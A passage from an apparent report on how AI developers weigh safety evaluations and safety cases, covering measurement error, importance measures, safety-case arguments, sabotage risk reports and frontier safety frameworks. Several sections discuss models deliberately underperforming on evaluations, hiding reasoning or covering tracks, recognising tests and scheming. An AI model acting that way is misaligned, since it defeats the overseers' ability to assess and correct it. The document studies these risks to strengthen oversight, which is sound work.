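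Measurement error gives the minimum range over which to vary a numerical score. Suppose a model scores 0.58 on a test with an alarm threshold of 0.60 and a standard error of 0.03. The score is two-thirds of a standard error below the threshold. If the errors follow a normal distribution and nothing else is known about the model, there is about a 25% chance that its true value is above the threshold. A repeat test would have its own error, so the chance that it would score above 0.60 is higher, about 32%.

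The risk of wrongly clearing a model grows when several results fall just below their thresholds. If three independent tests each leave a 25% chance that the true value is above the threshold, there is a 58% chance that at least one of the true values is above its threshold. Under the one-alarm rule, the developer would clear the model even though an alarm was probably warranted.

The published standard error may also be too small. When a language model grades the answers, the usual calculation leaves out variation due to the choice of grading model and the wording of the prompt. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that in tests of safety and political ideology, standard errors calculated the usual way were 53% to 70% smaller than corrected ones. If the same were true of the test above, the real standard error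 would be between 0.064 and 0.10, and the chance of a true value above the threshold would be 38% to 42%. The correction matters even more for a score of 0.50, where it raises the chance from 0.04% (with a standard error of 0.03) to between 6% and 16%.

Adding more items does not solve this problem. On 141 items from a safety benchmark, Messing attributed 44% of the variance to differences between the three grading models, and that part stays the same however many items there are. The share of variance connected with the graders was 73% for the full panel and stayed between 68% and 83% when he dropped each grader in turn, so the disagreement did not come from a single bad grader.

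Another approach is to calculate how much an evaluation's result would have to change to reverse the verdict, then judge whether a change that large is plausible. Medical researchers call this threshold analysis. In *A threshold analysis assessed the credibility of conclusions from network meta-analysis*, Caldwell, Ades and colleagues (2016) calculated how biased the evidence on each comparison between two treatments would have to be to change the recommendation, and what the new recommendation would be. *Using threshold analysis to assess the robustness of public health intervention recommendations* applied the method to accident prevention in homes with young children. The recommendation on preventing falls was robust, but a small change in the evidence would have overturned the one on preventing poisoning.

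### Removing a test

Removing a test can affect the verdict differently from changing its result. If A, B and C raise no alarms under the one-alarm rule, all three can be decisive, because an alarm from any one would change the verdict. But removing any one leaves the model cleared. A developer who checked only by removing tests would conclude that none of the three mattered, and could use the same reasoning to run no tests. The rule therefore has to specify what happens when a test is missing. If the policy requires that test, it should delay the release.

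If the verdict depends on an average score, the developer must also decide what to do with the missing test's weight. Suppose a model has danger scores of 90, 60 and 30, and the developer blocks any model whose average is above 55. The average is 60, so the model is blocked. If the developer drops the test that gave 60 and averages the other two, the result is still 60 and the model is still blocked. But if the developer replaces the missing score with a zero, the average falls to 40 and the model passes.

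Nuclear engineers also assess the loss of a safety feature separately from its improvement. *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications* (Vesely, Davis and colleagues, 1983), a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, defined two measures. "Risk achievement worth" measures how important a feature is for keeping risk at its present level, and "risk reduction worth" measures how much improving the feature could lower risk. A feature can score high on one and low on the other.

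Removing tests one at a time can miss an important dependence. If two tests always agree, removing one never changes the verdict under the one-alarm rule, but removing both might. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched for small groups of votes whose removal would change a ranking of AI models. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers, removing 0.003% of the votes changed which model came first. Rankings from MT-bench, which uses expert judges and carefully written prompts, were much more robust.

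Huang and colleagues used an approximation to find the influential votes, because there were too many combinations to try them all. They then recalculated the ranking without those votes, so every change they reported is real, though the method may miss others. A developer with ten tests doesn't need the approximation, since it can try all 1,024 combinations of tests to keep or remove.

### Measuring influence in advance

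A developer can also use the leave-one-out method to estimate how much each test is likely to matter before it has any results. Suppose tests A, B and C are independent and have 25%, 5% and 1% chances of raising an alarm. Under the one-alarm rule, the chance that the model is blocked is 1 − 0.75 × 0.95 × 0.99, or 29.5%. It falls to 6.0% without A, 25.8% without B and 28.8% without C.

Each reduction is the probability that only that test raises an alarm. This is 23.5% for A, 3.7% for B and 0.7% for C, or about 28% in total. The remaining 1.5% is the probability that two or more tests raise alarms, which makes the verdict overdetermined.

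The Birnbaum measure, from reliability engineering, shows how much a machine depends on one of its parts. Rausand's *Component Importance* gives three equivalent definitions for independent parts, one of which is the probability that the part is critical. For a test, the measure is the chance that the release is blocked if the test raises an alarm, minus the chance if it doesn't. A is critical when neither B nor C raises an alarm, and the probability of that is 0.95 × 0.99, or 94%. The figures for B and C are 74% and 71%.

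C's Birnbaum measure is nearly as high as B's, although C raises an alarm only a fifth as often, because the measure does not depend on a test's own alarm probability. Multiplying the measure by that probability gives the leave-one-out reduction, which for C is 0.71 × 1% = 0.7%. If every test had a 50% chance of an alarm, the Birnbaum measure would equal the share of combinations of the other tests' results in which a test is critical, which is the basis of the Banzhaf index.

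A test's Shapley value is the amount it adds to the probability of a block, averaged over every order in which the developer could add the tests. Shapley (1967) described it in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* as a player's expected marginal worth to a randomly formed coalition. Test A adds 25 percentage points if it comes first but 23.5 if it comes last, because B or C may already have blocked the model. Its Shapley value is 24.3 points, compared with 4.4 for B and 0.9 for C.

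Unlike the leave-one-out reductions, Shapley values always add up to the total, apart from rounding. They also handle duplicate tests better. If the only two tests always agree, and each raises an alarm 25% of the time, leave-one-out gives both a value of zero, while Shapley gives each 12.5 percentage points.

Under the one-alarm rule, all three methods rank independent tests by their alarm probabilities, but they can disagree under other rules. The table compares the one-alarm rule with a rule that requires two alarms, even after a test is removed. Under the two-alarm rule, the total chance of a block is 1.5% before any test is removed.

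| Rule and measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm: leave-one-out, points | 23.5 | 3.7 | 0.7 |
| One alarm: Birnbaum | 94% | 74% | 71% |
| One alarm: Shapley, points | 24.3 | 4.4 | 0.9 |
| Two alarms: leave-one-out, points | 1.5 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| Two alarms: Birnbaum | 6% | 26% | 28% |
| Two alarms: Shapley, points | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

When two alarms are required to block a model, the Birnbaum measure ranks C first and A last, the reverse of the other two measures. C is critical when exactly one of A and B raises an alarm, which happens often because A often raises one. A is critical only when exactly one of B and C raises an alarm, which is rare. But most blocked models have an alarm from A, so removing A prevents the most blocks.

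*Component Importance Based on Dependence Measures* (Hellmich, 2016) describes a similar reversal between the Birnbaum measure and a covariance-based measure. The covariance measure is the Birnbaum measure multiplied by p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the component works. With these alarm probabilities and the two-alarm rule, the covariance measure ranks B first.

Developers should therefore choose a measure based on what they need to decide. The Birnbaum measure helps them decide which test to make more accurate, and leave-one-out is better for deciding which test to drop. NRC's *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* notes that different measures give different insights into which parts of a nuclear plant matter, and that an expert panel makes the final classification.

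Shapley values can mislead when people use them to explain results that are already known. Suppose tests A and B each have a 50% chance of raising an alarm, and either alarm blocks the model. A raises an alarm and B does not. A common way to compute Shapley values in machine learning compares the probability of a block when each result is known with the probability when it is unknown. This gives A a value of 3/8 and B a value of −1/8. But A's alarm was enough to block the model, so B's result made no difference.

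*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that the problem is worse for some yes-or-no rules, where an input that belongs to no minimal sufficient set gets a higher value than one that does. *From SHAP Scores to Feature Importance Scores* (2024) describes alternatives that calculate the values from whether a set of inputs is sufficient. In the two-test example, this approach gives A a value of 1 and B a value of 0.

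### A procedure before release

To find its decisive evaluations, a developer needs the aggregation rule, the results, a plausible range for each result and a list of evaluations that could fail for the same reason. It can then take these steps:

1. Before seeing the results, write down the rule, the possible verdicts and what happens if an evaluation is missing. Decide how to set the plausible ranges, for example as two standard errors on either side of the score, with an allowance for differences between graders and prompts.
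2. Apply the rule to the actual results and record the verdict.
3. Move each result to both ends of its range while keeping the others fixed. If the verdict changes, mark the evaluation as decisive, and record the smallest change that was enough and the new verdict.
4. Change results in pairs, then in threes, to find overdetermined verdicts. Record the degree of responsibility of each result, counting only plausible changes.
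5. Remove each evaluation in turn, then each group that could fail for the same reason, and record whether the verdict changes.
6. Repeat or improve the decisive evaluations if there is time, and give the full record to the people who will approve the release.

If a more alarming result can never lead to a safer verdict, the developer only needs to check the ends of each range. Otherwise, the developer must also try values in between. Either way, a computer can do the calculations quickly if the rule is a formula, since fifty evaluations form only 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three.

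Suppose three tests each have an alarm threshold of 0.60 and a standard error of 0.03, and the model scores 0.58, 0.45 and 0.30. Within two standard errors, only the score of 0.58 could plausibly have crossed the threshold, so only that test is decisive under the one-alarm rule. If the rule requires two alarms, no test is decisive, and no plausible pair of changes in step 4 would alter the verdict.

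The developer could then spend its remaining time on the test that scored 0.58. If a larger test halved the standard error and gave the same score, the chance that the true value was above the threshold would fall from 25% to 9%. Messing projected that using three prompts and three graders instead of one of each would reduce the standard error on the safety benchmark by 49%, at nine times the cost. A developer may be able to afford that for one or two evaluations but not for fifty.

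The procedure does not show whether the rule is good. If a rule ignored every biology test, the procedure would classify all of them as informational, however alarming their results. It also cannot reveal a danger that none of the evaluations covers.

### When there is no explicit rule

If a developer relies on holistic judgement, there is no rule to apply in steps 2 to 5. For example, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* criticises OpenAI's framework for letting its Safety Advisory Group judge whether safeguards are sufficient, which makes the decision "vulnerable to discretion". The framework lists tests that could inform that judgement but does not commit OpenAI to running them.

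The developer can still try several rules that its experts consider reasonable. If A and B raise alarms and C does not, A has a degree of responsibility of 1/2 under the one-alarm rule and 1 under the two-alarm rule. If the two rules seem equally likely, the expected degree is 3/4. Chockler and Halpern call this kind of average the degree of blame, and use it when someone does not know all the facts or how the world works. An evaluation that is decisive under every reasonable rule probably mattered to the verdict. If the answer varies from rule to rule, the developer cannot tell from this calculation whether the evaluation mattered.

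A more direct method is to give a second panel the same evidence with one result changed. If it reaches a different verdict, the changed result may be the reason, but the two panels might also have disagreed about the original evidence. The developer would need several panels for each version to tell which, and few companies could find enough qualified people to do this for dozens of evaluations. Asking the original panel what it would have decided if that result had been different requires no new panels, but its members would be predicting their own judgement.

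Outsiders may not know which evidence the decision-makers considered. Google DeepMind published an argument that its models lacked the abilities needed for scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals of their own, and cited it in the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) compared these documents with the company's safety framework. The reviewers could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used the argument in deciding to deploy Gemini 2.5 or had produced it only as research.

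## What safety-case arguments show about which evidence is needed

Google DeepMind's argument about scheming was a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that the British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965 and that fields such as car manufacturing and health care later adopted them. Because a safety case sets out how each piece of evidence supports the verdict, a reader can often tell which pieces were necessary for it, even if nobody used a formula to reach the verdict.

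### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case starts with a top claim, such as "this model poses no unacceptable cyber risk if deployed". This is too broad to test, so the developer breaks it into subclaims until each is specific enough for evidence to support, for example "the model scored no higher than a beginner on these tasks". The developer also states the context, such as who will have access to the model, and any assumptions not supported by evidence.

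Developers usually draw the argument as a tree, in one of two notations. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) has six kinds of element and Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) has three. They correspond roughly as follows:

| Part of the argument | GSN | CAE |
|---|---|---|
| Statement that needs support | Goal | Claim |
| Reasoning that links it to narrower statements | Strategy, sometimes with a justification | Argument |
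| Test result or other support | Solution | Evidence |
| Assumption | Assumption | Side-claim attached to an argument |
| Setting in which the statement applies | Context | Usually part of the claim's wording |

Two kinds of CAE argument are especially common in AI safety cases. Decomposition splits a claim into parts, with a side-claim that the parts cover the whole claim. Substitution replaces a claim with a similar one that is easier to test. For example, a developer may replace "the model is bad at finding security flaws" with "the model fails this set of flaw-finding tasks", with a side-claim that the tasks are representative of real flaws. Side-claims are easy to overlook because they are drawn at the side of the diagram, but they are often the main source of remaining doubt (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025, *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*).

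### Needed claims and independent support

Subclaims can support a claim jointly or independently. If a developer claims that its model cannot help anyone make biological or chemical weapons, it needs one subclaim about biology and another about chemistry, and neither can replace the other. But if the developer supports the biology subclaim with both an uplift study and a red-teaming exercise, either might be enough by itself. The study and the exercise are independent if they would fail for different reasons.

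A reader can find the evidence that the top claim cannot do without by working down from the top of the tree. Where a step needs all its subclaims, the reader follows every branch. Where a claim has several lines of support that are each sufficient, only the evidence and side-claims that all of them depend on are indispensable. In the terms used for aggregation rules, evidence is indispensable if it belongs to every minimal sufficient set.

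The diagram alone may not show which kind of support a claim has. Both kinds have the same CAE shape in Bloomfield and Rushby's diagrams, so the reader has to look at the wording of the argument. Bloomfield and Rushby think each line of argument removes some of the doubts about a claim, and that the developer should accept the claim only when both lines are sound. They reject the idea that "if you don't like one subcase, you can use the other". If one line fails, the claim still has some support, and whether that is enough depends on how much confidence the release decision requires.

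### A cyber inability argument

An inability argument holds that a model is safe because it is not capable of causing serious harm, even without safeguards. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketched one that divided the top claim into a number of capability "red lines", with evidence that the model had not crossed each. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked out a more detailed version for cyberattacks. It has four main stages:

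1. The developer divides cyber risk into conventional attacks and novel ones, which do not resemble any known attack.
2. For conventional attacks, it lists risk models. Each consists of an attacker, a type of attack and a target, such as a technical non-expert who uses the model to find or exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. The developer tests at least the easiest ones, because a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.
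3. For each risk model, it chooses proxy tasks. In the example, these are two sets of challenges in which the model must find a hidden string in a computer system. One set tests finding flaws and the other tests exploiting them. The pass marks come from how well attackers of different skill levels would score.
4. The developer runs the tests in one or more setups, such as the model working alone or helping a person, and argues that it tried hard enough to bring out the model's full ability.

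The example risk model covers finding or exploiting flaws, so the AI model has to score below the threshold on both sets of tasks. The one-alarm rule therefore applies, and a single high score invalidates the safety argument.

A low score proves much less by itself. It supports the claim about conventional attacks only if eight other claims also hold: the developer chose the right risk models, the tasks resemble real attacks, the thresholds match real attackers' skills, nothing else about the tasks matters, the setups were suitable, the testers drew out the model's abilities, the model did not underperform on purpose, and nothing else made its scores misleadingly low. The template offers these kinds of support:

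| Claim | Support in the template | Can the claim lose one item? |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the tested skills | Scores on both sets of tasks | No |
| The tasks and thresholds are realistic | Experiments with people; expert estimates | Possibly |
| The testers drew out the model's abilities | Documents and audits; tracking of new techniques; fine-tuning | Possibly |
| The model did not underperform on purpose | Fine-tuning | No |
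| Nothing else made the scores misleadingly low | None | There is none to lose |
| Novel attacks pose no unacceptable risk | Monitoring; a plan to revise the safety case; an emergency plan | No |

Fine-tuning, which here means further training on examples of good solutions, supports two claims. It is one of several reasons to believe that the testers drew out the model's abilities, and it is the only direct evidence that the model was not deliberately underperforming. Poor examples would weaken both claims. Goemans and colleagues consider deliberate underperformance less relevant to a safety case that deals only with misuse by people, so a developer could reasonably omit the second claim from such a case.

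Feakins and colleagues object that the claim about novel attacks has evidence attached but no argument. Readers therefore have to work out for themselves which evidence is needed. All three pieces of evidence seem necessary, because the developer has to notice a new attack, realise that the safety case no longer holds and take the model offline.

The template suited the models of 2024. OpenAI has since rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical in cybersecurity, which rules out an inability argument for that model. A developer can instead make a control argument, that safeguards would stop a capable model from causing harm, or a trustworthiness argument, that the model would not cause harm even if it could. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute have sketched a safety case based on control. The choice of argument determines which evidence is needed. A high score on a hacking test refutes an inability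 argument but not a control argument, which a failed safeguard test could refute.

Feakins and colleagues want AI safety cases to include evidence from a system's whole life. They point out that an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, rather than because it completed its tests without crashing. By this standard, a developer would also need records of earlier decisions, such as changes to training that limit a model's knowledge of weapons, because an evaluation just before release could not replace those records.

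### How confidence combines

Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as either true or false, and suggest adding probabilities in future work. Suppose that a top claim needs four subclaims and the developer is 95% confident in each. If the subclaims are independent, the chance that all four are true is 0.95^4, or 81%. If they are not, it can be as high as 95%, when they are always true or false together. It cannot be lower than 80%, because the four doubts of 5% add up to at most 20%. In general, with confidence c1 to cn in n needed subclaims:

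- if they are independent, confidence that all are true = c1 × c2 × ... × cn
- in any case, confidence that all are true ≥ 1 − [(1 − c1) + ... + (1 − cn)], or 0 if this is negative

These figures measure confidence in the argument. If a subclaim were false, the top claim could still be true, but this argument would no longer support it.

Confidence in a safety case falls quickly as the number of claims it needs grows. The cyber template needs nine claims to hold, the low score and the eight claims around it. If each is 95% likely, the chance that all nine hold is 63% if they are independent and at least 55% even if they are not. Raising that minimum to 95% would take more than 99.4% confidence in each claim.

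Independent lines of support raise confidence in a claim, because the claim loses its support only if every line fails. With two lines at 90%, the chance that both fail is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, which leaves 99% confidence. This holds only if nothing can undermine both. If the lines always fail together, confidence stays at 90%.

Even a small shared weakness removes much of the benefit of a second line of evidence. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a flaw that would ruin both lines, such as a model that underperforms on every test, and that each line still has a 90% chance of holding overall. Both then fail about 5.3% of the time, so confidence is 94.7%, compared with 99% if the lines were independent. Adding more lines with the same weakness could not raise confidence above 95%.

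Bloomfield and Rushby account for weaknesses shared by different lines of evidence with a side-claim that the lines are diverse enough. In their example, 95% confidence from testing software and 90% from analysing its code combine to give 99.5%. Multiplying this by 90% confidence in the side-claim gives about 89.5%. That is lower than the 95% from testing alone, so it makes more sense as a cautious lower limit than as a best estimate.

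Some of the claims a safety case needs describe steps that must happen in order. Bloomfield and Rushby take an example from Barrett and colleagues, who studied a claim that a developer would withdraw a dangerous AI function within a week. They put confidence at 48% for detecting a new attack, 81% for revising the safety case in time and 56% for taking the system offline. Each figure is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding, so the figures can be multiplied even though the steps are not independent. This gives 22% confidence in the whole claim, and the detection step has the most room for improvement.

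If the subclaims cover separate parts of the risk, Bloomfield and Rushby average the confidence in each, weighted by its share of the risk. For example, if three groups of hazards account for 60%, 30% and 10% of the risk, and confidence in handling them is 90%, 95% and 80%, overall confidence is 90.5%. This average can hide a serious weakness in a subclaim that covers only a small share of the risk.

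### Defeaters and Assurance 2.0

A defeater is a reason why an argument might fail. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes between rebutting and undercutting defeaters. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that a claim is false, such as a case in which a beginner used the model to break into a power station. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt a claim without showing that it is false. In the cyber template, for example, commercial pressure could lead evaluators to choose tasks on which the model does badly, so the scores would be accurate but would be weak evidence about real attacks.

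Recording defeaters helps a reader see which evidence matters. A claim may still hold if a defeater affects only one of several independent lines of support, but a defeater that affects a side-claim or evidence shared by several branches can weaken the top-level claim.

Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Bloomfield and Rushby, requires a safety case to include a search for defeaters, which are reasons the argument might be wrong. According to *Assurance 2.0* (2020), the argument should come close to a deductive proof, in which the truth of the subclaims and side-claims guarantees the claim above them. The developer then looks for defeaters and either answers each one or shows that the risk it leaves is negligible. Because small doubts can add up, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that ten unresolved warnings from a code checker might be acceptable when a hundred would not be. They calculate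 probabilities only after these steps.

The method requires that no credible new information be able to change the assessment. This is realistic for a small program that engineers understand almost completely, but much less realistic for a large language model.

### Objections to calculated confidence

In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway (2016) tested whether twelve such techniques can be trusted. They found examples in which nine gave implausible results. The published papers on two of the other three contained no worked example to reproduce, and the example for the third was unsuitable.

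One test extended an argument from two hazards to 21 and made the evidence for one hazard very poor. The technique's score for the claim that the developer had dealt with every hazard fell only from 0.80 to 0.77, which was still acceptable. Merging 19 of the well-supported hazards into one then lowered the score to 0.08, although the system and the evidence were the same. With another technique, confidence in the system's safety fell only from 90% to 86% when confidence that the list of hazards was complete was cut from 99.9% to 0.1%.

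Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method would stop before the calculation in the worst of these cases, because it first requires every subclaim to be credible, and an argument with one very weak subclaim would fail. Their method also multiplies confidence in the subclaims by confidence in the side-claim. For example, 90% confidence in the subclaims and 85% confidence in the side-claim that the list of hazards is complete give 76.5%. If confidence in the side-claim were 0.1%, the result would be close to zero.

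Bloomfield and Rushby are less convincing about how a developer divides up the claims. The average of two subclaims at 95% and 50% is 72.5%, but if the developer splits the stronger one into ten subclaims at 95%, the average rises to 90.9%. They call this contrived, because real arguments have natural divisions and each smaller piece would have weaker support. Their own formula offers a better answer. If each subclaim's weight is its share of the risk, the ten pieces split the original's weight and the average stays at 72.5%.

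Graydon and Holloway's broader objection still stands. They found no good evidence that typical safety analysts would get trustworthy figures from any of the techniques, and no reliable data on how strongly each kind of evidence supports each kind of claim. They proposed checking whether different analysts reach similar figures and whether systems with higher scores have fewer accidents. Bloomfield and Rushby answer the counterexamples with mathematics and worked examples rather than such trials, and they describe the probabilities in one of their examples as "plucked from the air". They recommend the calculations mainly for comparing arguments and deciding where more evidence would help. That use seems reasonable, but a total of 95% would give a developer little basis for releasing a model.

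### Anthropic's arguments about misalignment

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) assessed the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, where sabotage means misaligned actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It concluded that the risk was very low but not completely negligible. The report's structure is similar to a safety case's, but Bowman and colleagues called it a risk report because they were estimating the current risk, not arguing that it was below a level set in advance.

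The argument covered nine ways in which sabotage could lead to catastrophe, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors. The verdict needed the risk from each to be low, and also needed the nine risks to add up to a low total. Three general claims supported all nine:

- **Claim 1:** Opus 4 was unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that required it to work alone for more than tens of minutes.
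- **Claim 2:** It could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks.
- **Claim 3:** It was unlikely to have dangerous goals that were stable across conversations.

Anthropic did not consider these claims sufficient by themselves, so it also examined each of the nine paths separately.

The three claims are only partly independent. A model that wanted to cause harm might still be unable to do so or to conceal it, but a mistake about the model's ability to hide its goals could weaken Claims 2 and 3 together. Anthropic used Claim 1 to support Claim 2, reasoning that an unreliable model would struggle to hide a motive. Claim 3 depended heavily on an assessment of the model's behaviour, and a model that could hide its goals might have distorted the results.

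METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) found this kind of weakness. METR agreed with Claim 1 but only "mostly" with Claims 2 and 3. It thought a model might learn to conceal a simple goal, or to recognise a test, without any complex reasoning. METR raised three significant issues and nine minor ones but considered none likely to change the conclusion. It still thought the risk was very low, largely because of experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited capabilities. Claim 1 therefore probably mattered more to METR than the other two.

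One of METR's minor criticisms was that Anthropic had not made clear how important each piece of evidence was. For Claim 1, Anthropic cited evaluation results, informal early tests and the model's similarity to its predecessors, without indicating which mattered most. METR recommended that Anthropic identify the critical evidence, meaning evidence that would change the conclusion if it "came out different or was found to be incorrect". This definition is close to that of a decisive evaluation, but it also covers evidence other than test results.

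METR also gave Anthropic a checklist of ten assumptions that it expected its assessment to depend on. Three of the assumptions were that training had not silently reduced a relevant capability, that nobody had seen the model deliberately underperform on evaluations, and that METR's access was good enough to bring out roughly the best performance Anthropic had seen. Anthropic completed the checklist, but METR could not publish the answers. METR interviewed one Anthropic employee to check the answers and noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

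One of the assumptions turned out to be doubtful. Anthropic first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to leave incriminating thoughts out. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The evaluation scores did not change, but a side-claim behind several of them became weaker.

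Claim 1 could not support the verdict for long, because Claude Mythos 5 had saturated METR's software tasks by 2026. The first two claims in the sabotage section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* for February 2026 concern prior expectations and the alignment assessment. The prior expectations rest partly on experience with earlier models, the incentives that training creates, and the difficulty researchers have had deliberately producing subtly misaligned models. These arguments depend more on what a model is inclined to do than on what it cannot do.

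In March 2026, METR (2026) published its review of a separate sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, although it considered several subclaims weak without more analysis and experiments. It disagreed mainly about how well the alignment assessment could detect problems. METR thought the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results, and it knew of some mild misaligned behaviour that the assessment had missed. It also said it would have been less confident in the conclusion if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic did not have that evidence when it decided to release the model.

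Anthropic kept the "very low" rating for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but described the risk as higher than for previous models. It changed the rating to "low" in the *Risk Report* of August 14 and attributed the change to the cybersecurity incidents (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026).

If the August report's eight claims follow the February structure, the incidents most directly weakened the claim about prior expectations, which rested partly on a good record with earlier models. They may also have weakened the claim based on the alignment assessment, if that assessment gave no warning of such behaviour. The incidents were not planned test scores, so a developer that varied only those scores to see what could change the verdict would have missed them.

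## What developers' policies and model reports disclose about weighting

Frontier safety policies usually explain what follows from a verdict in more detail than how to reach one. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars deployment of a model that reaches a High threshold until safeguards sufficiently minimise the associated risks. A model that reaches a Critical threshold also needs such safeguards during development. The framework dates from April 2025, but OpenAI (2026) still called it the foundation of its approach in May 2026, when it published a separate document on Californian and European law.

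OpenAI gives many of its tests an "indicative threshold", a score suggesting that a model may have the capability in question. Its Preparedness Framework has no formula for combining these tests, so people must decide how many need to cross their thresholds and how much weight to give an expert's opinion relative to a score. The Safety Advisory Group can recommend deployment, further evaluation or stronger protections. OpenAI's leadership then makes the final decision, according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.

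Anthropic's policy originally paired capability levels with required safeguards, and the company promised to pause if it could not put them in place in time. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes this design and the substantially different one that replaced it in February 2026. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, sets detailed rules for risk reports, including their contents, publication, redaction and external review. Anthropic therefore judges overall risk through a written argument, in which an incident can count for more than a test score.

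In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz called flexibility the new policy's fundamental design principle. That flexibility makes the verdict harder to check, although external review can partly compensate. Anthropic says that since April the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's board, has been able to request outside review of risk reports and approve the reviewers.

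Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, a model that reaches an alert threshold in early-warning evaluations gets a closer, holistic assessment of whether it has reached a "critical capability level". In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks, but Google DeepMind concluded that it fell short of the capability level.

Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 starts from catastrophic scenarios. Meta promised to stop developing any model that would uniquely enable someone to carry out one of these scenarios, and not to release a model that would help significantly without uniquely enabling it. Because of the word "uniquely", the decision depends partly on what other tools are available, so the same test results could count against a model one year and not the next.

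xAI came closest to a formula in its Risk Management Framework of August 2025. Its models must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests about biology and chemistry, and must lie less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that puts models under pressure to be dishonest. The policies also differ in who decides and what the public can expect to see:

| Developer | Who decides | What it promises to share |
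|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Company leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | The scope and results of testing, the reasons for deployment and other facts that were decisive |
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Risk reports, with redactions |
| Google DeepMind | Internal governance bodies | Information for governments if a model poses a serious unmitigated risk |
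| Meta | Senior leadership | Information about testing, in model cards and research papers |
| xAI | Staff responsible for each risk | Benchmark results for major releases |

OpenAI's promise to publish decisive facts comes closest to a promise to identify decisive evaluations. It does not require the company to say whether each test was decisive or what other result would have changed its decision.

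### Biology results for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives enough detail on biology to show how much of a verdict a reader can reconstruct. OpenAI ran four tests for each of two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it can meaningfully help a novice create a known severe threat. It reaches Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole engineering process without human intervention.

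| Test | Level | Threshold | Score | Score allowing for refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | High | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Published lab protocols | High | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | High | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Unpublished lab protocols | High | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |
| Packaging of viral vectors | Critical | 0.600 | 0.528 | – |
| Effects of protein mutations | Critical | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
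| Coronavirus cell entry | Critical | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Virus evolution (lower is better) | Critical | 9.40 | 13.13 | 12.58 |

For the High tests, the last column gives an upper bound on the score by counting every refusal as a success. For the Critical tests, it gives the score of a helpful-only version of the model where OpenAI reported that score separately.

OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra should "precautionarily be treated as High", essentially because the model exceeded the thresholds on three of the four High tests, and that it was not Critical because it exceeded none of the thresholds on the other four tests. OpenAI used these biology tests to judge the whole biological and chemical category, reasoning that biological threats could be more severe than chemical ones.

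A reader can tell that a High verdict does not require alarms from all four High tests, but not whether it requires one, two or three. Even assuming that an extra alarm never makes the verdict safer, the High verdict on GPT-6 Astra shows the outcome for only two of the 16 possible patterns of results: the one that occurred and the one with four alarms. The Critical verdict shows the outcome for only one, the pattern with no alarms.

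The missing number of required alarms matters because GPT-6 Astra refused some questions. Its unadjusted score on the tacit-knowledge test was below the threshold, so only two of the four unadjusted scores raise an alarm. If the High verdict requires three alarms, it depends on how OpenAI treats the refused questions, but if it requires one or two, the unadjusted scores are enough.

OpenAI's adjustment seems reasonable. The scores on the 60 tacit-knowledge questions correspond to 38 correct answers, 16 refusals or incomplete safe answers, and 6 errors. Excluding the 16, as SecureBio does with refusals, gives 38 out of 44, or 86%, which is still above the 80% threshold. But the standard error on 44 questions is about 5 points, so the result could plausibly have fallen below 80%. The tacit-knowledge test was therefore decisive under a three-alarm rule, while the virology score was too far above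 its threshold for a plausible change to matter.

OpenAI is considering retiring the tacit-knowledge test and the test on unpublished protocols because both may be saturated. Of the two tests that would remain, one was above its threshold and the other below. The published reasoning does not show what the verdict would have been based on those two alone.

OpenAI acknowledged that further wet-lab uplift studies might change the High verdict, which implies that a good study of people doing laboratory work would count for more than the four question sets. It did not specify how small the uplift would have to be to change the verdict.

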